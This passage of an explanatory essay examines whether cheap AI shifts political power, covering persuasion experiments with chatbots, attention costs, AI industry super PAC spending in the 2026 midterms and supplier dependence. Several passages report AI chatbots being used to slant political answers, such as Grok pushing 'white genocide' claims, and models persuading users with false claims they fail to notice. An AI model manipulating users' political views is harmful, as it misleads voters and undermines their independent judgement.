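Several other assumptions limit how well the model applies to real elections. The two elites alternate in power on a fixed schedule, whatever voters think of them, and only the one in power can influence opinion. Voters never change their minds on their own or turn against an elite that tries to manipulate them. Polarisation in the model means only that opinion is close to evenly split, so it doesn't cover hostility between the two camps. Kunievsky also leaves out the harms of polarisation, such as political violence, and does not estimate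 how much AI lowers the cost of changing a whole country's opinion.

A different model, in *Empirical validation of the polarization transition in a double-random field model* (2025), implies that polarisation can entrench the strong. Heavy campaign spending can push voters into a polarised state that opponents find hard to reverse, which helps the dominant candidate in a partisan district. In Kunievsky's model, a divided public is easy to tip either way. The two models therefore differ on how hard it is to shift a polarised public, which is what matters most for entrenchment.

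### Whether strong actors have any use for more labour

Those who think cheap AI spreads power would reply that strong actors already have about as much labour as they can use. Early adoption data partly fit this claim. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) found that incumbents were about 20 percent less likely than challengers to use AI-generated content, but that better-funded campaigns were slightly more likely to use it than poorer ones.

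The strong may be slow to use cheap AI and still gain a lot from it in the end. Schneier argued in *The Battle for Power on the Internet* that dissidents and other marginal groups were quick to use the internet, while large institutions took longer but "had more power to magnify" once they learned how to use it.

Strong actors can also use AI to save money on work they already do and spend it on something scarcer. If a trade association needs thirty policy staff instead of forty, at $150,000 each per year, it saves $1.5 million a year. The savings could pay for advertising, a lawsuit, or a lobbyist who used to work for an important committee chair.

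How much the association gains depends partly on whether it owns the scarce input or has to buy it. Its membership list and reputation become more useful at no extra cost. But if every large organisation spends its savings on television, the price of airtime will rise and much of the money will go to the stations. Clients could also bid up the fees of well-connected lobbyists. Large organisations would then gain less advantage over each other than we would expect from their savings alone. Small groups would still lose ground, because they would face the same higher prices with much smaller savings.

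Cheap labour also lets strong actors pursue aims that used to cost more than they were worth. Suppose 2,000 tenants of a large property company each owe it $900. If the legal work to sue each tenant costs $1,200, the company writes off the debts. If AI cuts that cost to $200, the company can spend $400,000 to pursue the full $1.8 million. The company may have had enough lawyers before, but only because small claims weren't worth pursuing.

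The tenants can use AI too, but each has to learn how to answer a claim and turn up in court, while the company sets up its system once. In *Rewiring Democracy*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) suggest ways to discourage the spread of AI-initiated lawsuits, liens and evictions, including a court fee that rises as the same party files more cases. A landlord with a single claim would pay the ordinary fee, while the company's 2,000th claim could cost more than the $900 it was trying to recover.

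## The case that voters' attention, not labour, sets the limit

Political scientists' tests of persuasion on real voters suggest that campaigns already had more to say than voters wanted to hear. If so, cheaper writing and analysis will change little. The tests also give reason to doubt that more or better messages change how people vote, which is assumed both by people who expect cheap AI to help challengers and by people who expect it to strengthen incumbents. In the rent control example, this meant assuming that every $50 spent on distribution wins a vote.

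In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Cheap AI labour mostly helps with an earlier step, producing the message. A campaign that pays nothing for writing still has to get people to read its leaflets, and those who do may vote as they would have anyway.

### How often campaign contact changes a vote

The best evidence on acceptance comes from field experiments, in which a real campaign contacts some voters and not others, usually chosen at random. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) covers 49 of them. Forty came from earlier research on mail, phone calls, canvassing, leaflets and advertising. Kalla and Broockman ran the other nine in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a national canvassing organisation.

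In the earlier experiments, contact during the last two months of a general election moved votes by an average of 0.13 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that contact persuades about 1 in 800 voters, and the most optimistic estimate they think the data could support is 1 in 175.

In the earlier example of a state house candidate with $20,000, AI savings paid for about 12,900 extra pieces of mail. That mail wins 16 votes at the best guess of one vote per 800 pieces, or 74 at one vote per 175. On the best guess, postage alone costs $560 per vote, and AI doesn't reduce postage. A letter from an unknown candidate might do better than average, but Kalla and Broockman found the same lack of effect at every level of government, in both close and one-sided races.

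In the Working America experiments that measured opinion in the final two months of the 2016 campaign, hearing a canvasser's pitch for a candidate had no detectable effect on average. Working America first recruited voters into online surveys on many subjects. Its canvassers then visited them, giving some the pitch and others an unrelated message. Kalla and Broockman compared only people who had come to the door, so everyone in the first group had heard the pitch face to face, and the result can't be explained by voters missing the message. Competing visits don't explain it either, because the vast majority of voters in these races had received no other persuasive visit.

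Kalla and Broockman argue that by the end of a general election, most voters have learned what they want to know from the news and rely on the candidates' party labels for the rest. Earlier contact can work for a while. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, Working America's visits in late August and early September raised support for the Democrat by about six points. The effect had disappeared when the group surveyed the same people closer to election day. Visits made in the last weeks of the campaign had no effect even at first.

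Campaign contact has a larger effect when voters can't rely on party labels. In experiments on ballot measures, it moved votes by an average of 3.2 points. Most of the mail experiments among these found effects of around two points, which at 70 cents a letter is about $35 in postage per vote. The average in primaries was 4.5 points, but it rests on seven estimates and its margin of error includes zero. Working America's visits to voters before Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary raised support for its candidate by 11 points, measured a week later.

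These exceptions matter for both sides of the dispute over cheap AI. Mark Meckler's prediction that candidates without big funding would win was about primaries, where contacting voters is more likely to win votes. The rent control example was about a referendum, so the assumption that money wins votes is safer there than in a race for governor.

Most of the experiments in the review measured the effect of a single contact, not of total spending, and many effects too small to detect could add up over a whole campaign. Kalla and Broockman also had little evidence on television and online advertising. They did find that campaigns can get supporters to vote. Canvassing in North Carolina raised turnout by nearly two points. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to find its supporters and remind them to vote than to argue with everyone else.

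### What it costs to start a conversation

A chatbot might persuade voters whom a leaflet would not, because it can answer their objections. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested this in two survey experiments with 10,417 people, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research.

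In the first experiment, some participants had a text conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or a video on an unrelated subject. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about five points of that remained five weeks later. In the second experiment, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage.

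These participants were paid for their attention. To find out what it costs to get people's attention elsewhere, Chen and colleagues bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the AI added about five cents per conversation, bringing the total to $3.68. If one conversation in twenty changes a mind for at least a few weeks, as the five-point effect implies, each persuaded person would cost about $74, or $73 if the AI were free.

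Offering people $1 to chat cut the cost of a conversation to $2.64, or $53 per persuaded person. But that counts all 102 people who typed at least one message. Only 73 of them typed a second, and counting only those people brings the cost back up to about $73 per persuaded person. On Prolific, a conversation costs around $2.39, or $48 per persuaded person, but the site has only about 110,000 active users in the United States. Chatting with all of them would win about 5,500 votes nationwide.

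Chen and colleagues compare this range of $48 to $74 with $100 per persuaded voter for advertising. The comparison depends heavily on how much of an effect measured in a survey remains in the real world, where people are not paid to watch. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate this for YouTube ads that viewers can't skip. The median estimate was 14 percent, with a range of 1 to 60 percent. For their calculation, Chen and colleagues assumed 1 percent for ads, because field experiments so often find minimal effects, and 100 percent for chatbots.

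The table below applies the same percentages to both. It uses their prices of 5 cents per ad view and $3.68 per conversation, and their lasting survey effect of five points.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Cost per person persuaded by an ad | Cost per person persuaded by a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $100 | $7,360 |
| 14 percent | $7 | $526 |
| 60 percent | $1.67 | $123 |
| 100 percent | $1 | $74 |

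Chen and colleagues compare the ad's cost in the top row with the chatbot's cost in the bottom row. Within any one row, the chatbot costs about 74 times as much as the ad. The chatbot probably does keep more of its effect, since someone who types a reply has at least read something. But Chen and colleagues also found that people recruited on Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta, so assuming the chatbot keeps 100 percent of its effect is probably too generous.

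The figures for ads are uncertain too. A cost of $7 per vote is hard to believe, because $1 million would then win about 140,000 votes. Applying Kalla and Broockman's best guess of 1 in 800 to an ad view that costs five cents gives $40 per vote. Chen and colleagues also count each persuaded person as a vote, but they measured support for a policy, and someone who changes their mind about college tuition may still vote for the same party.

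None of these assumptions changes the price of a conversation. AI accounts for only a little over 1 percent of that price, and the rest is exposure cost. At $3.68 per conversation, the chatbot is only about a quarter cheaper than a paid canvasser. A canvasser who earns $20 an hour, knocks on twelve doors in that time and finds someone home at four of them costs $5 per conversation. A campaign that uses the chatbot no longer pays the canvasser's wages, but it pays most of that money to Meta to find people to talk to.

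### Newer chatbots and expert persuaders

Newer chatbots have outperformed campaign ads, which earlier models only matched. In August 2025, three of the same researchers tested four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that the chatbots raised support for in-state tuition by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign ad. On the minimum wage, they moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an ad from the earlier study. A second round that November produced the same ranking of developers, with Anthropic's model the most persuasive and xAI's the least.

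This matters more for costs than cheaper computing does. If the lasting effect is also about 1.5 times as large, the cost of persuading someone through Meta falls from $74 to $49, whereas free AI would save only a dollar. Better AI can therefore weaken the attention argument far more than cheaper AI can.

The strongest evidence that chatbots can change minds comes from Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again.

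The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, received pay for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did. It also beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations before the study, and Hackenburg's team paid them £140 an hour.

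To find the source of this lead, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a tool for practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. The debaters improved only slightly, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters vanished.

Normally the AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Slowing the AI down cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

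It is less certain that the claims themselves persuade people. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments, conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Conversations that urged people to act, such as by calling a state representative, were associated with larger changes of opinion. Neither finding comes from randomly assigning the number or type of claims.

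The speed test shows one way in which labour is a limit. Once a conversation has started, a human persuader can't look up and write arguments fast enough, and AI removes that constraint. But the other person still has to read the replies. Six replies of 294 words come to nearly 1,800 words, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, so 14 minutes of their attention cost about £2.80. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They also note that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

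Most of the effect had also faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4, leaving the AI ahead by only 1.5 points. At Meta's price of $3.68 per conversation, a 1.9-point effect works out to $194 for each person still persuaded months later. This figure is rough because it combines a British result with American prices.

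In the fourth experiment, the AI and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children asked participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI raised 21.3 pence per person more than a conversation on an unrelated topic, and the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' earlier conversations had a detectable effect on giving. Fading matters less here than in an election, because the charity keeps the money already raised. But the typical conversation took 10 minutes, and 21 pence would not pay for that much attention, though participants could give at most £1.

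A campaign could try to keep the effects of its conversations from fading by holding them just before election day, but Kalla and Broockman found contact least effective then in general elections. Hackenburg's team measured opinions on policies, which often lack a clear party label, so their results don't show whether a chatbot could persuade a committed Republican to vote for a Democrat in the last week of a campaign. The old field experiments don't answer that question either, because their canvassers couldn't match a chatbot's 37 factual claims in 15 minutes.

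### Getting voters to reply

Campaigns are now texting voters to try to start conversations between them and AI. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Javaid (2026) describes bots that sound like candidates, chat with thousands of potential voters at once and learn what each of them wants. One supplier, Convos, sends mass texts hoping to start conversations. Its co-founder Tom Carroll told Deseret News (2026) that anyone who gets a text can reply at any time until the campaign ends.

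The cost of each conversation depends mostly on what share of recipients reply. Suppose a text costs three cents to send. If one recipient in 100 replies, each conversation costs $3 plus a few cents for AI, similar to the cost of one bought through Meta. If one in 1,000 replies, each conversation costs $30 plus the same few cents.

Making texts cheaper to send can reduce how many people reply. Americans received an estimated 15 billion political texts in 2022, or about 50 per phone, according to Washingtonian (2024). By early October 2024, as many as half of all automated texts were political. The magazine also reports that these texts were very lucrative for the senders. A fundraising text can pay for itself if a few keen supporters respond, without changing anyone's mind. Persuasion has to reach less interested people, who are the most likely to block the number.

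Voters may also think less of a campaign that sends them a chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Each person named an issue they cared about and read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to discuss it with them. The study randomly varied whether a human or a chatbot would do the talking and whether the aim was to inform or persuade.

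On seven-point scales, people in both countries rated AI outreach nearly 0.6 points less acceptable than human outreach. They rated the organisation behind it about half a point lower, and were 0.4 to 0.5 points more inclined to avoid campaign contact in future. They also saw AI outreach as less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. Saying openly that the aim was to persuade drew similarly negative reactions, whether a human or an AI did the talking.

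But people were no less willing to talk with an AI than with a human. Average willingness was already below the midpoint of the scale, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest it had little room to fall. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot. All of these answers are about a described encounter with an opposing campaign, so people might react differently to a real conversation or to a campaign they agree with.

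Voters may dislike AI messages and still be persuaded by them. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot was as persuasive when it identified itself as an AI as when it claimed to be human. A campaign that uses AI could therefore persuade voters and still damage its reputation. Andrew Cuomo drew widespread criticism for his AI-made ads about Zohran Mamdani in New York's 2025 mayoral race, according to FiftyPlusOne.

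This may also harm other campaigns. If AI texts from a wealthy campaign make voters block unknown numbers, its poorer rivals will find it harder to reach those voters, even if the rivals never use AI.

### What money can buy

A campaign can pay for attention, but in a small district it may run out of people willing to chat. When Chen and colleagues offered $1 for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the ad and 73 of them typed at least two messages. In a state house district with 20,000 adults, the same rate would give about 177 conversations, which would cost around $650 and persuade nine people.

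A candidate with a total budget of $20,000 can afford that as easily as an opponent who spends $140,000 on mail. To start more conversations, the richer candidate would have to offer people more money, knock on doors or find another way to interrupt them. In this setting, the shortage of willing listeners reduces the richer candidate's advantage.

In a state with 20 million adults, all these figures are a thousand times larger. The conversations would cost about $650,000 and persuade nearly 9,000 people. A well-funded Senate campaign could pay for that from one week's advertising budget, while a challenger with $300,000 could afford less than half of it. Money therefore makes more difference in large electorates, at least until campaigns run out of willing listeners there too.

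Money can also help a campaign find the few voters whom contact will persuade. Kalla and Broockman found three cases in which contact seemed to work late in a general election, though they warn that these could be flukes. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion rights group surveyed voters to find those who agreed with it, then sent them mail correcting mistaken beliefs about the Republican senator's record. The mail raised support for his opponent by about four points. In North Carolina in 2016, Working America found that a flyer attacking the Republican governor seemed to win over Black voters but put off white voters, so it took many white voters off its list.

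In their own summary of the research, Kalla and Broockman estimate that in one state this kind of testing produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. AI can analyse such a test cheaply, but the campaign still has to survey and contact thousands of real voters months before the election, which most small campaigns can't afford. Simulated voters would be much cheaper, but relying on them assumes that the simulation can already predict who is persuadable, which Working America could learn only by experiment.

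Some attention can't be bought. A party's supporters open its emails because they already trust it, and a union's members may answer a message from their representative that they would ignore from a stranger. In Hackenburg's experiments, the persuaders and their partners were strangers, and the researchers note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. Officeholders get news coverage that a challenger would have to buy. The companies that run popular chatbots already have an audience because people come to them with political questions.

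Candidates may also earn attention in person. In one experiment, visits from the candidate raised support by about 21 points, but the plausible range ran from almost nothing to 41 points. Later studies in Britain and Italy found smaller effects. If personal visits work even modestly, a state house candidate who spends less time writing and more time knocking on doors gains attention that a richer opponent can't buy in large amounts. But in a Senate race, a candidate can visit only a tiny fraction of the voters.

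Who benefits from scarce attention therefore depends on the type of contest. In a general election between two parties, neither side can easily win over the other's voters by spending money, which favours the party that already has the most supporters in the district. Money can win more votes in a primary or referendum, which favours whoever can pay to reach people or already has an audience. An organisation with 50,000 members who read its messages can start a conversation with one of them for about five cents, while a newcomer without a following pays $3.68.

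## The case that power moves to the companies that supply AI

Supplier power is the influence of those who build, own or set the rules for AI systems, as distinct from those who use them. It could grow even if every campaign had the same tools. A newcomer who spends $3.68 to start a conversation with a voter pays nearly all of it to Meta, and Meta earns the same whichever candidate wins.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* argues that power could move to AI suppliers because developers decide which positions their models will argue for. Suppose both sides in a referendum on taxing data centres subscribe to the same chatbot. If it argues equally well for both, their efforts largely cancel out. But if its developer has trained it to argue hard against the tax and to give the tax's supporters only a balanced summary, the opponents get more help persuading voters. Hackenburg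 and colleagues say suppliers could favour one side in this way, but report no case of it.

A supplier can also influence the people who talk to its chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes to talk about politics. At the price Chen and colleagues paid for ads, a campaign would have to pay Meta $363 million to start 100 million conversations, but the company behind a popular chatbot pays nothing to start them. If that company caused a lasting shift in opinion of a tenth of a percentage point among 100 million users, it would change 100,000 people's minds.

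Users might not notice when a model tells them something false. In Hackenburg's experiments, whether people thought their conversation partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so a developer's choices affect how much false information users take in.

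A clumsy change to a chatbot is easier to spot than a subtle one. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed quickly, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions. The edit was too crude to last, but it altered political answers for a great many people at once.

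The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, is more concerned with market power. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* argues that a few large technology companies control much of the infrastructure, data and distribution that AI products need, and that smaller AI firms depend on those companies. If so, everyone can have a cheap AI subscription and still have no say over the technology.

### What a model will do, and for whom

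Developers already decide which political work their models may do. In January 2024 a super PAC supporting Dean Phillips, Joe Biden's long-shot rival for the Democratic nomination, launched a chatbot that imitated Phillips. A startup called Delphi had made it with OpenAI's technology. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account without any involvement from a court or election official. It cited its rules against political campaigning and against impersonating people without their consent, and Delphi took the chatbot down.

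AI companies' rules on political use differ and can change between elections. OpenAI's October 2025 policy barred political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban until September 2025, when it began to allow more political writing and research but still banned deceptive uses and voter targeting.

Bans on using AI for political campaigning are hard to enforce against ordinary writing, because a request for a fundraising email looks much the same whether it comes from a candidate or a food bank. Most political professionals now use AI every week. But a public chatbot with a candidate's name on it is easy to find. A broad ban may therefore do most harm to outsiders, who are more likely to try something new and visible, while established campaigns keep drafting emails with AI unnoticed.

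Developers can also withhold a system from most customers. In March 2024 OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which could imitate a voice from a 15-second recording, but gave it only to a small group of partners, partly because of the risks in an election year. That January, phone calls imitating Biden's voice had urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. But other companies already sold voice cloning, so OpenAI's decision could not keep the technology out of politics. Withholding a system has much more effect when no competitor offers anything comparable.

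### Who paid for the AI super PACs

Suppliers can also spend money on politics, as other industries do. AI developers, executives and investors donated more than $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, which advocates limits on political spending. The money went to super PACs and to groups that spend on elections without naming their donors.

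The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. By April 2026, the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

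Public First, a rival network, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's sister nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not disclose its donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that the money does not go to elections. A large gift for other work can still free a group's remaining funds for campaigning.

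Both networks have separate arms for helping Democrats and Republicans, and both accept some regulation and favour protecting children online. They disagree most about whether federal rules should override state ones. Each network's policies suit its funders' commercial positions. Molly White, who tracks the industry's political spending, said in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

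Meta concentrated on the states. It funded super PACs that tried to shape AI policy in Texas and California, and joined Google in backing another that worked on California's legislative races. Counts of spending on Congress exclude this money, although states have passed some of the AI laws that matter most to the companies.

### The New York primary and the November results

*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That is less than 1 percent of the more than $12 billion spent on political advertising in the 2026 cycle. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that Elon Musk alone contributed more than $400 million. Musk owns a leading AI developer through SpaceX, but he made most of his fortune elsewhere and his donations don't count as AI super PAC spending.

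About $50.2 million of the $79 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. One Democratic primary, in New York's 12th congressional district, probably explains much of the difference. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman running in that primary, had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Estimates of all AI and technology money in the race reach $29 million.

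Bores came second, although Public First, which backed him, had outspent Leading the Future. Leading the Future kept him out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law and also campaigned on AI safety. Neither network had spent much to elect Lasher, and Fortune (2026) reports that he told both companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

Most of the two networks' ads hardly mentioned AI. An early ad against Bores did attack state AI laws as a "chaotic patchwork", but an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, was more typical. It called him a "MAGA warrior", and its closest reference to AI was his support for technology investment to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 showing the ad, and Gober won the nomination. Voters could not have known from the ad that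 they were being asked to settle a dispute about AI regulation.

The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, most of their total. This fits the evidence that campaign contact works better when voters can't rely on party labels. But AI and cryptocurrency groups "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries in March, Fortune (2026) reports. By late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left when the election ended.

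The table shows how the AI groups fared in some of the closer races. Most of the figures come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
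| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
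| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won in November |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group. Guardrails Alliance campaigns for stronger regulation and, unlike the two big networks, made AI the subject of its ads.

### Whether the money bought anything

The money may still have had an effect despite these losses. Republicans did badly across the country, and Stan reports that most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost. Some might have lost by more without the help. In South Carolina, however, the winner, Annie Andrews, used the industry's support against her opponent by calling her "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that opposition to data centres helped to shape key races, while pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending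 into victories.

The groups' wins are no better as evidence, because the groups chose so many safe seats. AI super PACs copied this approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Fairshake still advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. A donation to a candidate who is certain to win can't change the result, though it may earn some goodwill.

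White told NPR that the super PACs mostly wanted to send a message to other candidates, and that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. Leading the Future could have succeeded at this even though Lasher won. A legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might drop an AI bill without anyone knowing. But the same legislator would also have seen Public First spend $15 million on Bores's behalf, and Lasher win after supporting the same law. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race while openly attacking AI super PACs, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

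Campaign Legal Center argues that AI companies' earlier donations to Donald Trump's inauguration brought them clear "returns" in influence over policy. The companies got some policies they wanted, but the administration may have favoured those policies anyway. The industry has had less success in Congress, which is a better test of whether money brings influence. As of summer 2026, federal AI legislation had stalled. That may suit companies that want few rules, but it leaves Leading the Future without the national law it wants.

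Lobbying gets less attention than election spending but goes on every year. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to the watchdog group Issue One. A company can more easily influence the details of a bill in a private meeting than make an election depend on them.

The best evidence that AI companies cannot buy elections is a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the companies can afford to keep trying. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, and the $180 million that the whole industry gave is less than 0.02 percent of either company's value. Their rivalry limits what they can achieve where they disagree, as in New York, but not where their interests coincide, as on tax breaks for data centres.

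### Dependence on a few vendors

A campaign that does most of its writing and analysis with AI needs its supplier to keep serving it until election day. The Democratic National Committee, for example, bars the main rivals to Google's Gemini, so a change in Google's rules or prices would affect everyone there who relies on Gemini. Many smaller campaigns buy their AI from a consultancy whose product is built on a developer's model, and they may not find out whose model it is until it stops working.

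Governments are in a stronger position because they buy in bulk and write the laws. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1, and Google offered its own for 47 cents. The companies can't have made a profit at those prices. The most likely reason for the offers is that agencies tend to keep software once their staff rely on it.

How much power this gives a vendor depends mainly on the cost of switching. Suppose a state agency pays $100,000 a year for an AI system that checks benefit claims, and moving to an equally good rival would cost $500,000 in testing and retraining. The vendor could impose a one-time price increase of nearly $500,000, and the agency would still lose money by leaving. If the agency has dismissed the forty clerks who used to check claims, it can't threaten to go back to them either. It could protect itself by keeping some of the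 clerks, or by testing a second system before it needs one.

When AI helps to make official decisions, shared errors are a bigger concern than price. If a dozen agencies use one model to summarise public comments, a flaw in how it treats certain arguments will affect all twelve. The agencies would be less likely to make the same errors if each used a different model or its own team of clerks.

### What competition and open-weight models can do

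Competition is the main check on supplier power. A developer that refuses to work for one party loses the business to a rival, and a chatbot with an obvious slant gives its users a reason to leave. Competition works less well when all the leading developers adopt similar rules, or when users can't detect a slant.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without the developer's permission. In late 2026 the best of these models are only some months behind the best closed ones. Last spring's best model is good enough for leaflets, research and letters to officials. The gap may matter more in persuasion, where Anthropic's models went from matching campaign ads to beating them within three months.

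Running an open model can be almost free or quite expensive, depending on its size. At half a byte per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters takes up about four gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes, so it needs a server with eight data-centre chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. If such a server rents for $20 an hour, a 30-day month costs $14,400.

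Chen and colleagues paid five cents in AI costs per conversation. At that price, a campaign would need 288,000 conversations a month before renting its own server became cheaper. It would have to spend more than $1 million on Meta ads to start that many. A small group would do better to pay a hosting company that runs an open model for many customers. Several companies can host the same model, so the group can switch if one raises its price or turns it away.

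The table compares a small group's position with each type of model.

| Issue | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer bans political use | The group may lose access | The group can usually carry on, though the licence may set limits |
| The developer changes or withdraws the model | The group has to adapt | The group can keep the old version |
| The developer has trained in a political slant | The group can't remove it | The group can try to, if it has the skill |
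| Computing | Included in the price | The group buys or rents it |
| Reaching voters | The group pays for ads, postage or canvassers | The same |

Downloading an open-weight model is easier than removing its slant. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and some avoid subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. A specialist can retrain a model to discuss these subjects, but a tenants' association is unlikely to have someone with that skill. A US campaign would also have to consider how voters would react to its use of a Chinese model.

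Open models also free richer opponents from developers' rules. If every leading developer bans automated voter targeting, a well-funded campaign can still hire engineers to do it with an open model and its own voter file. A small group may have the same legal right to do this but lack both the engineers and the data. In that case, the open model removes the protection that the developers' ban gave the small group.

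Open models also leave a few companies in control of what is needed to build better ones. A group can keep a model it has downloaded but can't train a successor, so it depends for newer models on companies that may stop releasing them. Training and running the largest models takes advanced chips, data centres and a lot of capital. Nvidia, which designs many of those chips, has become the world's most valuable company.

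Voters have some power over data centres. In November 2026 they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, despite the industry's political spending. These votes will make it harder for companies to build new ones, but companies that already own data centres may gain, because the computing power they control becomes scarcer.

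## Whether cheaper campaigning helps challengers more than incumbents

Cheap AI can open elections to outsiders only if it helps challengers more than incumbents, who can buy the same software. Election results don't yet settle whether it does. But political scientists have spent half a century studying what campaign money does for each side, and a tool that does paid work for almost nothing affects a campaign much as extra money would.

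### When both sides' costs fall together

Economists often model an election as a contest in which a candidate's chance of winning depends on how much effort each side puts in. If one candidate's effort is *x* and the other's is *y*, the first wins with probability

xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)

The exponent *r* measures how much campaign effort affects who wins. When *r* is zero, each candidate has an even chance, however hard either one campaigns. As *r* rises, the bigger campaign becomes more likely to win.

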